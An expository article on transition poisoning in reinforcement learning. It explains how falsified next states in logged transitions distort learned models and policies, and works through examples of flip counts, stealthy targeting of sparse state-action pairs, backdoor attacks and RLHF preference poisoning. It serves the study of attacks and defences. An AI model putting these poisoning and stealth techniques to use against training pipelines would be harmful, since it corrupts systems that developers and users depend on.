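# Transition poisoning in reinforcement learning: how falsified next states change what an agent learns

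## How an agent learns from recorded transitions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting on its environment and observing what follows. The agent stores its experience as short records called transitions. Each transition contains the situation the agent was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the situation that came next. In a transition poisoning attack, someone falsifies the next situation in some of these records. The agent then learns the wrong consequences of its actions and bases its decisions on them.

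### States, actions and values

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019), an early study of poisoning against reinforcement learners, writes it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. R(s, a) is the expected reward, a single number, for taking action a in state s. P is the transition kernel: P(s'|s, a) is the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The kernel therefore contains a probability distribution over next states for every pair of a state and an action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

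Each step the agent takes produces one transition record, (s, a, r, s'), which contains the state, action, reward and next state. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy that yields the most reward over time.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count toward the total the agent tries to maximize. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead, so the agent has a slight reason to prefer the shorter route. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

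Two functions keep track of these sums. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a in state s and only then follows the policy. For the best policy, V(s) is simply the largest of the action values available in s, and the two functions satisfy the Bellman equation:

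Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) V(s')

The sum runs over all possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might follow. Once the agent has the correct Q, it can choose well by taking the action with the largest Q in each state.

The next state enters this equation only through the second term. A false next state can therefore mislead the agent only to the extent that its value differs from the true state's, and γ scales down that difference. An agent with γ = 0 would be immune. In many tasks the reward also depends on where the agent lands, so Murphy defines R(s, a) as an average over next states. But the record stores the reward separately, so an attacker who rewrites s' without changing r does not affect the learner's estimate of the first term.

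### Learning with a model

At first, the agent does not know P or R and has only recorded transitions. One approach, called model-based learning, is to estimate P and R from these records and then use the estimates to work out the best behaviour.

When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the reconstruction is a matter of counting. Write N(s, a) for the number of records in which the agent took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s') for the number of those that ended in s'. The estimated kernel is

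P̂(s'|s, a) = N(s, a, s') / N(s, a)

If the agent has pushed a door ten times and it opened seven times, the estimated probability that a push opens it is 0.7. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, because no other transition probabilities make the observed next states more probable. The agent estimates the reward for each state and action by averaging the rewards recorded for them.

The learner then plans by putting its estimates into the Bellman equation and solving it, for instance by value iteration. Value iteration starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side of the equation, takes the best action's value in each state as the new guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the exact solution for the estimated environment, which may differ from the real one.

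Treating an estimate as though it were the truth is called certainty equivalence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, traces the principle to work on dynamic programming in the 1950s and describes it as a surprisingly competitive baseline. Theory partly supports this. In *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) studied learners that may sample any action in any state, in tasks of fixed length whose dynamics can change from step to step. They proved that when the tolerated chance of failure is small, no algorithm can beat certainty equivalence in the worst case by more than a constant factor in the number of samples. The method is justified because the estimated environment approaches the real one as records accumulate, but this holds only if the real environment produced the next states in those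 records. The learner also ignores the uncertainty in its estimate when it plans. Observing a next state in 7 of 10 transitions gives the same kernel and the same behaviour as observing it in 7,000 of 10,000.

Ma and colleagues use an example small enough to solve by hand, with two states, A and B, two actions, stay and move, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The data consist of four records, each giving the state, action, reward and next state: (A, stay, 1, A), (A, move, 0, B), (B, stay, 1, B) and (B, move, 0, A). Counting these transitions gives a deterministic kernel. Staying forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so both states have value 10. In either state, the action value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for staying and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for moving, so the learner stays.

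The example also shows how the Bellman equation limits the effect of false next states. If an attacker swaps A and B in the last entries of any of these records, the agent learns the same values, because both states are worth 10. An attacker can change what the agent learns only where some states are worth more than others, which is true of nearly every task people would want to automate.

### Learning without a model

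Model-free learners skip the reconstruction. The best known is Q-learning, which keeps a table of guesses for Q(s, a) and adjusts one entry for each record it processes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ V(s') − Q(s, a) ]

Here V(s') is the largest current guess among the actions available in s', and the learning rate η scales each adjustment. The quantity r + γ V(s') is the training target. It is a sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation that uses the one next state in the record instead of averaging over all next states.

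A Q table can be much smaller than a model. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues note that the size of a model grows with the square of the number of states, while a Q table grows only in proportion to the number of states. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the model has ten million entries and the Q table has ten thousand.

Murphy follows Q-learning through a world of three squares in a column, with an exit at each end and a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom. All value estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate η is 1. In the first episode the agent leaves by the bottom, and the value of going down from the lowest square becomes 1. In the second episode the agent steps down from the middle square into the lowest one, so the value of going down from the middle becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode the value of going down from the top square becomes 0.9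 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value spread from the lowest square to the middle and then to the top only because each record listed the square below as the next state. If the second episode's record of stepping down from the middle had listed the top exit instead, the target would have been 0, and at that point the middle square would have had no positive value to pass to the top one.

Falsified transitions can corrupt what an agent learns even if it never computes a kernel, because its results still depend on the transition frequencies in its data. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) stresses that Q-learning's updates never refer to the kernel directly, but the proof still requires the transitions to come from an appropriate distribution. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved the stronger result that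 Q-learning on a fixed batch of records converges to the optimal values of the MDP whose transition probabilities are N(s, a, s') / N(s, a). These are the same counts that the model-based learner uses. (Where the batch has no record of an action in some state, the table keeps its starting value.) In *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning*, Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues (2020) extended a theorem that Richard Sutton published in 1988 to prove a parallel result for a simpler algorithm, which evaluates a given policy instead of searching for the best one.

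Model-based and model-free learners therefore depend equally on s', at least when they use tables. The model-based learner includes s' in its counts, while the model-free learner uses it in its targets, and repeated updates weight each s' by how often it appears. The equivalence is weaker in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace tables, because changing a network's estimate for one state affects its estimates for others, and training may not converge. The target still contains V(s'), however, and deep learners that plan usually use a world model, a network trained to predict next states from the same kind of record.

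### Where the records come from

An online learner gathers its own records. It acts, observes the result, updates its policy and repeats, usually taking some random actions so that it does not miss good options. An offline, or batch, learner uses a fixed dataset produced by another policy, such as a human driver or an older controller, and cannot try actions itself. Offline learning suits tasks where experiments are expensive or dangerous.

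Mistakes persist when an agent learns only from records and cannot act. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with two agents that used the same algorithm on a simulated hopping robot. One agent acted, and both learned from its records for a million steps. The agent that did not act performed much worse in every trial. They suggest that a learner often assigns unrealistically high values to actions it has seen little of. The acting agent can try such an action, get less reward than predicted and correct the value, but the other agent has no way to test it.

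The same reasoning suggests that an online learner has some natural protection from false records, mainly from those that make a bad action look good, because the agent will try the action and get new evidence. When a false record makes a good action look bad, the agent tends to avoid that action and gets new evidence only if exploration happens to lead back to it. The protection also depends on the new evidence being true. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024), an attacker sits between the environment and the agent and can alter new records as they pass.

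### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is older than its use against reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. They date the first examples to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. They write that the attack applies to every kind of machine learning.

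Poisoning happens before or during training and changes the policy the agent ends up with. The other main family of attacks, called test-time attacks or evasion, deceives the agent while it runs and leaves its policy unchanged. Ma and colleagues illustrate evasion with an agent that has already learned the video game Pong. The attacker alters some pixels on the screen, so the agent misperceives the state of the game and moves down when it would have moved up. Once the attacker stops, the agent plays as well as before. A poisoned agent sees the screen correctly but makes the wrong move because it learned to, so the attacker doesn't need to interfere further. However, the attacker must reach the training data, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that interfering with training is not always feasible.

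A self-driving car might learn offline from a log that holds ten records of the same slow left turn, where nobody has ever crashed. In each record the reward is 0 and the next state is the street beyond, which the learner values at 10 based on other records. With γ = 0.9, the turn is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Driving on and taking a longer route is worth 7.5, so the learner turns left. Suppose someone then changes the next state in two of the ten records to "crashed", which the learner values at 0 based on true records elsewhere in the log. The rewards stay the same. By counting, the learner now estimates the chance of a crash at 0.2, and the value of the turn drops to 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2. Q-learning, run on the same log until it converges, also gives 7.2. Because this is less than 7.5, the car takes the longer route.

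## What counts as poisoning the next state

The edited driving log is a small example of transition poisoning. In general, the attacker picks some of the true records (s, a, r, s') and replaces s' in each with s̃', a state that did not follow, leaving the state, action and reward unchanged. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) define their attack this way in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* and cap the poisoned fraction, the share of records the attacker may alter.

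The attack does not change the real transition kernel, P. Li and colleagues state explicitly that their attacker, who can falsify rewards as well as next states, replaces entries in the data and never changes P. A left turn is therefore as safe after the attack as before it, and only the learner's estimate is wrong.

### Related attacks

One true record of the left turn is (junction, turn left, 0, street beyond). An attacker could interfere with this record, or with the car that learns from it, in several ways.

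| Attack | What the attacker does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Transition poisoning | Edits the next state in the log | (junction, turn left, 0, crashed) |
| Environment manipulation | Pours oil on the road, so that the car really crashes | (junction, turn left, 0, crashed) |
| State poisoning | Edits the current state in the log | (car park, turn left, 0, street beyond) |
| Reward-only poisoning | Edits the reward in the log | (junction, turn left, −5, street beyond) |
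| Action poisoning | Edits the action in the log | (junction, drive on, 0, street beyond) |
| Backdoor attack | Adds a sticker to the recorded scene and a reward for one action | (junction with sticker, turn left, 1, street beyond) |
| Test-time attack | Deceives the car's camera after training | The true record |

Transition poisoning and environment manipulation can produce the same record, but they differ in what happens next. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, let their attacker change the dynamics while an online agent is learning, which requires more than write access to a log. The environment then draws the next state from the altered kernel, and the agent is actually in that state when its next record begins. Every record accurately describes the altered environment. One of their examples is inventory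 management, where supply and demand in a market determine the next state. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, call this "changing the reality" and consider it more powerful than falsifying observations, and harder to defend against. They also point out that attackers often have no means of doing it.

An offline learner never acts, so during training it cannot tell whether an attacker changed the environment or edited the data. Rakhsha and colleagues note that their results carry over to the batch learners that Ma, Sun and colleagues studied in 2019, where the attacker edits the training data. Theorems about manipulated environments are therefore useful for studying transition poisoning too. The match is imperfect, because if the data contain only ten records of an action, an attacker can change its estimated probabilities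 only in steps of 0.1.

Action poisoning also gives the learner false beliefs about consequences. If the car turned left but the log lists "drive on", the learner will conclude that driving on leads to the street the car reached by turning left. Sun and colleagues show that the same record arises when the agent chooses to drive on and the attacker forces the steering wheel to the left. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treat manipulated dynamics as the stronger version of this, as if the attacker could substitute an action that isn't on the agent's list. An attacker who can only swap real actions can only produce next states that some real action would lead to. Sun and colleagues set edited actions aside because an agent can easily check a log against what it did. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks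 against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) nevertheless describes an attack in which the attacker waits until an episode has finished and then replaces logged actions with ones that never took place.

A backdoor is a hidden rule in the learned policy. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) describe an attacker who wants the agent to take a chosen action whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations, and to behave normally otherwise. Their attack edits states and rewards. Some of the next states also contain the trigger, which slightly changes the dynamics the learner sees, but apart from the trigger they are the states the agent would have reached without the attack. An attack can be both a backdoor attack and transition poisoning, because the first term describes the attacker's goal and the second the method. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning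 Pipelines* (2026) gives an example in which the attacker hides misleading dynamics in robot data that look safe. These dynamics take effect only when a world model processes the data, and they create a backdoor in the robot's policy.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish their attack from overwriting the parameters of a trained world model. Overwriting them could introduce the same errors without any false data, but it requires access to the deployed model.

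### Names in the literature

Researchers have not settled on a name for false next states. Rakhsha and colleagues use "environment poisoning" for real changes to rewards and dynamics, while Li and colleagues use it for edited records. In theoretical work on online learning, "corruption" usually means a change in where the agent actually goes. In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Chen, Du and Jamieson treat corruption as a change to the underlying system's transition probabilities. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), an adversary selects the rewards and transitions of some episodes.

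In offline deep reinforcement learning, "dynamics corruption" usually means a change to the data alone. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) write "next-states (or dynamics)", treating the two as the same thing, and simulate the attack by adding noise to recorded next states. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) also add noise to recorded next states and call this a "dynamics attack".

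"Transition poisoning" has more than one meaning too. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it for planting a backdoor trigger in a stored record, together with a false reward and sometimes a false action. Its "transition" is the triple (s, a, r), which has no next state to falsify. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) comes much closer to the sense used here, since its "transition poisoning" shuffles the next states in the later part of a trajectory. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they perturb states, actions, rewards or the model, so it has no separate class for false next states in the data. The quickest way to tell which attack a paper studies is to check whether the agent takes its next step from the false state. If it does, the attack has changed the environment.

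### What a threat model must fix

Two attackers who both falsify next states may have very different chances of success, depending on their access, knowledge, attack budget and goals. A threat model describes these four things.

The attacker may edit a finished dataset, intercept messages between the environment and the agent, or alter the replay buffer, the store of past records that many online learners train on. Hu and colleagues consider a developer who trains a world model on a large general dataset and then adapts it from time to time with records from deployed robots. They argue that an attacker can reach these later records more easily than the original training data, for instance through a compromised logging path or an insider with write access.

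Timing also matters, because an attacker who interferes during an episode must decide at each step whether to alter the data without knowing what will follow. Rathbun and colleagues point out that with the same access, the attacker could wait until the episode ends, look at all of it, and make the changes before the learner updates its policy. Waiting has an obvious advantage for falsifying next states, since the attacker can see where each action led and which records are worth changing.

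Sun and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. An omniscient attacker knows the environment's true rewards and dynamics, the learning algorithm, the agent's policies so far and all the data. A monitoring attacker lacks only the true rewards and dynamics, and a tapping attacker sees only the data. Other papers assume attackers between these levels. Rakhsha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the environment exactly but not the agent's algorithm, and Li and colleagues assume one who knows neither. Li and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if it knows the environment, whereas Sun and colleagues use the term for one that knows the learner. With an online learner, the attack model must also specify who moves first. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) explains that the standard model from robust statistics, in which an adversary sees the whole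 dataset and then changes a fraction of it, does not specify this order, because online data do not exist all at once.

Papers measure the attacker's budget in different units, which makes budgets hard to compare. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker change a fixed fraction of the records in any way. Sun and colleagues limit both the number of training rounds the attacker may poison and the size of the change in each. Rakhsha and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the distance between the true and altered kernels, which they compute for each state and action by adding up the absolute changes in probability. In the driving example, the estimated chance of a crash rose by 0.2 and the chance of reaching the street fell by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. If the whole log holds 10,000 records, the two altered ones are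 only 0.02% of it. An attacker who poisons a small fraction of the records can therefore still cause a large error about one action by concentrating on an action with few records.

A threat model should also state which false states the attacker may use. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows any state in the environment. Li and colleagues are stricter, because an impossible transition might give the attack away. Their attacker must choose from the reachable set,

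S'(s, a) = {s' : P(s'|s, a) > 0}

which contains every state that could really have followed. The attacker has to know this set, but not the probabilities in it. Li and colleagues call the assumption mild, since the attacker can learn the set by watching the agent.

How much this restriction protects the learner depends on the environment. If every action has only one possible outcome, the reachable set contains one state and the attacker has nothing to substitute. If outcomes are random, the restriction limits which states may appear but not how often. A crash that happens in one left turn out of a million is reachable, so an attacker may record it in two turns out of ten. A learner that checks only for impossible transitions would miss the change, but one that knew the usual crash rate would notice it. An attacker who knew the reachable set only from watching ten safe turns would not know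 that it includes a crash.

The reachable set is less useful when states are continuous, such as the joint angles of a robot, because a little random noise in the motion can make a vast range of states reachable. For these tasks, Hu and colleagues instead keep each false next state close to the true one, about as far from it as an unpoisoned world model's prediction would be.

Finally, attackers differ in their goals. Li and colleagues' attacker wants the agent to learn a particular behaviour, called the target policy, and requires the learner to value the target action above every alternative by a margin ε. Hu and colleagues' attacker only wants the agent to earn less reward. Sun and colleagues argue that this second goal is usually harder for an attacker who doesn't know the environment, since the attacker must first find out which behaviour is bad and then induce it. Hu and colleagues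 warn that even when the attacker knows a bad policy, there may be no world model that leads the agent to it and still looks close to the truth.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

In a trajectory, each state between the first and the last appears twice. If the agent goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the records are (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁) and (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂). An attacker who changes s₁ only in the earlier record creates a contradiction, because the agent then arrives in one state and departs from another. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines transition-level poisoning as edits made after data collection that leave subsequent records unchanged, which allows this contradiction. Many learners don't detect it because they draw records from the buffer in random order and don't compare neighbours, but anyone who put the records back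 in order could find it.

The attacker can avoid the contradiction by changing both copies, as Hu and colleagues do in one variant of their attack. This combines transition poisoning with state poisoning, and it can backfire. Suppose the attacker changes "street beyond" to "crashed" in two of the left-turn records and also in the records that follow them. The log now shows two cars driving on after a crash. If it has no other records of driving on after a crash, the learner values a crashed car the same as one driving on along the street beyond, which is 10 if driving on was the best choice there. The left turn is again worth 9, so the car turns left. The attacker could prevent this by marking the crash as the end of the journey and deleting the later records, or by choosing records that were already the last of their episode.

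Some datasets have no separate next state. *Minari* (2026), a standard format for sharing reinforcement learning data, stores each episode as one list of observations alongside lists of actions and rewards. The next state is the next observation in the list, so changing it always changes the following record's current state too. Pure transition poisoning becomes possible only after the learner's software has cut the list into records. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, therefore count only states, actions and rewards as elements that an attacker can corrupt independently in such data.

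Xu and colleagues work with the Decision Transformer, a learner that reads a trajectory as a sequence and predicts each action from the states, actions and reward totals before it. It never computes the value of a next state, so a false state misleads it about the situation in which someone took an action, not about where the action leads. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies preference data, which developers use to train language models. Each record in its datasets contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the response a person preferred. An attacker can flip the label, but there is no next state to change.

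Many transition formats include a flag for the end of an episode, and changing it can have the same effect as changing the next state. When the flag marks the episode as over, the learner adds no future value to its training target, just as if the agent had reached a state with zero value. Sun and colleagues mention this attack but leave it out because they consider it easier for the learner to detect and less influential than false states or rewards.

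An online agent's log can differ from the path the agent actually took. He et al. assume that the agent interacts with the true environment and that corruption occurs only when the software stores the records. In transition poisoning, the car reaches the street beyond, sees it correctly and drives on, but the buffer records a crash. If the attacker instead falsifies the message before the agent receives it, the agent also chooses its next action for a state it isn't in. Sun et al. classify both attacks together, but the second misleads the agent about its current state as well as about the results of its actions. It also removes the contradiction between neighbouring records, because the agent stores the false state as the end of one record and the start of the next.

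A broken sensor can produce the same data as an attacker. Xu and colleagues list sensors and human error as sources of corruption alongside malicious attacks. The noise experiments of Yang, Zhong and colleagues, which alter 30% of the records by random amounts on the scale of one standard deviation, could represent either faults or attacks. The learner's estimates depend only on the data, so a defence that works against every possible change to a given share of the records also works against faults affecting that share. A defence that works against faults may still fail against an attacker, who can target the records that matter most. He and colleagues accordingly test a second kind of corruption, in which an optimization procedure searches for the false values that a trained value function rates lowest. Faults and attacks may also leave different traces. A bad sensor reading normally enters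 both records that contain the state, whereas an edit to a single next state changes only one of them.

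## How false next states change the learned model and the policy

Suppose the learner has n records of action a in state s, and an attacker replaces the next state s' in one of them with s̃'. The count for s' falls by one and the count for s̃' rises by one, so a probability of 1/n moves from s' to s̃' in the estimated kernel. By the Bellman equation, the value of the action changes by

ΔQ(s, a) = γ (V(s̃') − V(s')) / n

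as long as the values of later states stay the same.

This formula limits the effect of a single record. The difference V(s̃') − V(s') can't exceed the gap between the most and the least valuable state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 one false record moves Q by at most 9/n. (Neural networks can assign far more extreme values to unfamiliar states, so the limit is less reliable there.)

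### From a false record to a worse policy

An agent begins in a state called Start, where it can take action a or action b. Both actions lead either to Good, which pays 1 per step for ever, or to Bad, which pays 0 for ever. Start itself pays 0, and γ = 0.9. Good is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and Bad is worth 0. The log contains 100 records of each action. Action a led to Good in 80 of them and action b in 50, and the rest ended in Bad. The learner computes

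Q(Start, a) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2

Q(Start, b) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5

and chooses a.

The attacker now changes the next state from Good to Bad in some of the records of a. Each flip lowers Q(Start, a) by 0.9 × 10/100 = 0.09. The two actions' values differ by 2.7, so 30 flips produce a tie. The first 29 flips don't change the agent's expected return, because a still has the higher estimated value. After 31 flips, only 49 records of a end in Good, Q(Start, a) is 4.41, and the learner switches to b. If the original frequencies match the true probabilities, the switch lowers the agent's expected return from 7.2 to 4.5.

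The attacker could also flip records of b from Bad to Good, and each flip would raise b's estimated value by 0.09. Any mix of 31 flips changes the decision, but the values the agent expects depend on the mix.

| Where the 31 flips go | Estimated Q(a) | Estimated Q(b) | Return the agent expects | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in a | 4.41 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 16 in a, 15 in b | 5.76 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 4.50 |
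| All in b | 7.20 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 4.50 |

When all the flips are in the records of a, the agent performs as well as it predicted, because the records of b are true. Comparing its predictions with its results would therefore not reveal the poisoning. When all the flips are in the records of b, the agent earns much less than it predicted.

With only 10 records of each action and the same frequencies, four flips would be enough. A counting argument by Zhang and colleagues shows that large environments always contain state-action pairs with a small share of the records. If there are 1,000 pairs, the one with the fewest records has at most a thousandth of the log, so altering 0.031% of the log is enough to alter 31% of that pair's records. Start is also an easy target because both actions can lead to both outcomes. In states where actions have different possible outcomes, an attacker may be unable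 to force the policy it wants.

### When the agent returns to the altered state

The agent never returns to Start, so the flips there leave the values of Good and Bad unchanged. A false record has a larger effect in states that the agent visits repeatedly. Suppose the log also has 100 records of the agent staying in Good, and the attacker changes the next state in one of them to Bad. The learned model then has a 1% chance of moving to Bad at every step in Good, so the learner values Good at 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.17, a loss of 0.83. The formula gives a loss of only 0.09 because it counts the risk at a single step.

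For a fixed policy, the full effect on the altered state's value is the one-step effect multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to that state under the poisoned transition estimate. The first visit counts as 1, and a visit t steps later counts as γ^t. The multiplier is 9.17 in this example and always lies between 1 and 1/(1 − γ).

The change in Good's value also lowers Q(Start, a) to 6.61 and Q(Start, b) to 4.13, but the learner still chooses a. Both actions lose the same proportion of their value, so even 99 flips in Good would leave their order, and therefore the policy, unchanged.

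A wrong value can still do harm if people use it to decide whether to deploy a policy. In medicine, for instance, researchers may estimate a treatment policy's value from old patient records because trying it would be dangerous. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked such estimates by altering the records that most influenced the result. Changing 3% to 5% of the observed states produced errors of more than 340% in a simulated HIV treatment task and more than 100% in Mountain Car, a standard control problem. Their attacker changed states in general, not only next states, and knew how the value was estimated. Lobo, Singh and colleagues point out that small errors in the values of later states can accumulate as they spread back to the first state, as the error in Good reached Start.

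In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) calculated how a policy's estimated value changes when one record is deleted, so that clinicians could check the records that affect the estimate most. They often found a chain of records leading to a high reward in which deleting any one had the same effect as deleting them all. Falsifying a record's next state could break such a chain just as deleting the record does. If the log contains only one route to a valuable outcome, with one record for each step, an attacker needs to alter only one record.

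### How kernel error limits value error

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong a policy's value can be when the learner's kernel is wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard version. With rewards between 0 and 1 that the learner knows correctly, it is

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γ ε_T / (2 (1 − γ)²)

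V is the policy's true value and V̂ is its value under the estimated kernel. ε_T is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated next-state probabilities, taken in the state where that sum is largest. Half of ε_T is the total probability that has moved between next states in that state.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. It appears twice in the bound because one wrong step can make the agent lose all the reward it would have collected over that horizon, and the agent may encounter the error again at each step. The possible loss therefore grows with the square of the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long and the bound 110 times as large.

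For the single flip in Good, ε_T is 0.02 and the bound is 0.9, close to the actual loss of 0.83. For 20 flips, ε_T is 0.4 and the bound is 18, although no state is worth more than 10. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the error misplace new probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100% of it. They correct this by tracking how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. Their bound is

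|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which gives 6.43 for 20 flips. They also prove that no better bound is possible, using a state that pays 1 for ever in the true environment but sometimes leads to a worthless state in the false one. This is the same situation as the flips in Good, so for a given kernel error those flips cause the largest value error possible.

Lobel and Parr also show that a learner that plans with a wrong model loses at most twice the largest value error. The factor of two arises because the learner may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses. Splitting the flips at Start between the two actions comes close to this worst case. The learner undervalues a by 1.44 and overvalues b by 1.35, and the agent loses 2.7.

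These bounds assume the worst error could occur in every state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states and actions a policy visits in the learned model. False records about states a policy never visits there don't change that policy's estimated value. An attacker therefore needs to falsify records along the route the agent would take, or make another route look attractive.

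### More data does not remove the error

When the records are true, an agent can get as close to the best policy as needed by collecting more data. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) proved in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* that planning with transition probabilities estimated by counting needs about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) records of each action in each state to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many records.

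Now suppose that an attacker selects a fixed fraction f of the records of (s, a) at random and redraws their next states from a distribution G. The untouched records still follow the true kernel P, and the others follow G. As the number of records grows, the learner's estimate tends to

(1 − f) P + f G

The random error still shrinks as the number of records grows, but the estimate converges to the wrong kernel. In the example, random variation in the data gives Q(Start, a) a standard deviation of 0.36 with 100 records and 0.036 with 10,000. Flipping the next state in 31% of the 10,000 records still lowers Q(Start, a) by 2.79.

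Choosing records at random is also wasteful because, if G always gives Bad, a fifth of the selected records of a will have ended in Bad anyway. The estimated chance of reaching Good becomes 0.8 × (1 − f), which drops below 0.5 only when f exceeds 0.375. The attacker therefore needs to select about 38 records in 100, compared with 31 if it can read the log and choose only those that end in Good.

Another reason false records do more harm than random variation is that an attacker can push every error in the same direction. Random errors in the probabilities of different next states partly cancel out when the learner averages over those states. Agarwal and colleagues found that a learner can plan well from true data even when it has too few records to estimate the kernel accurately.

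Robust learning methods don't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues analyse a learner that uses regression designed to tolerate corrupted data, and find that its guarantee still includes an error proportional to the poisoned fraction, even with infinite data. More data does help if the total amount of corruption stays fixed. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) proves that the extra loss of its robust offline learner is proportional to C/T, where C is the total corruption of the transition probabilities and T is the number of trajectories. Someone who tampers with a log once therefore loses influence as the log grows, while someone who controls 5% of the robots that supply the data keeps their influence however much data is collected.

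### Continuous states

A learner cannot count next states when states are continuous, such as positions and speeds, because it almost never sees the same one twice. It has to fit a formula to the records. In the simplest case the formula is s' = θs, and the learner chooses θ by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the recorded and predicted next states. The solution is

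θ̂ = Σ sᵢ s'ᵢ / Σ sᵢ²

If the attacker adds δ to the next state in record j, only one term of the upper sum changes, so the estimate shifts by

Δθ̂ = sⱼ δ / Σ sᵢ²

Suppose the true rule is s' = 0.9s and the learner has records at s = 1, 2 and 3. The true next states are 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7, and the squared states sum to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Changing the last next state from 2.7 to 3.3 shifts the estimate by 3 × 0.6/14 = 0.13, from 0.9 to about 1.03. The true system is stable, since its state shrinks towards zero, but in the learned model the state grows. Starting from 1, the true state after 20 steps is 0.12, but the learned model predicts 1.76. The same change of 0.6 in the record at s = 1 would have moved the estimate only to 0.94.

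This attack has two advantages over the attack on a table. A false record about s = 3 changes the learner's predictions for every other state, including those far outside the data, and the change grows in proportion to δ, with no upper limit.

When there are several state variables and the agent can act, the learner fits s' = As + Ba, where A and B are matrices. Writing z for the column of numbers that contains both s and a, a change δ in one next state shifts the two matrices, placed side by side, by

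δ zⱼᵀ (Σ zᵢ zᵢᵀ)⁻¹

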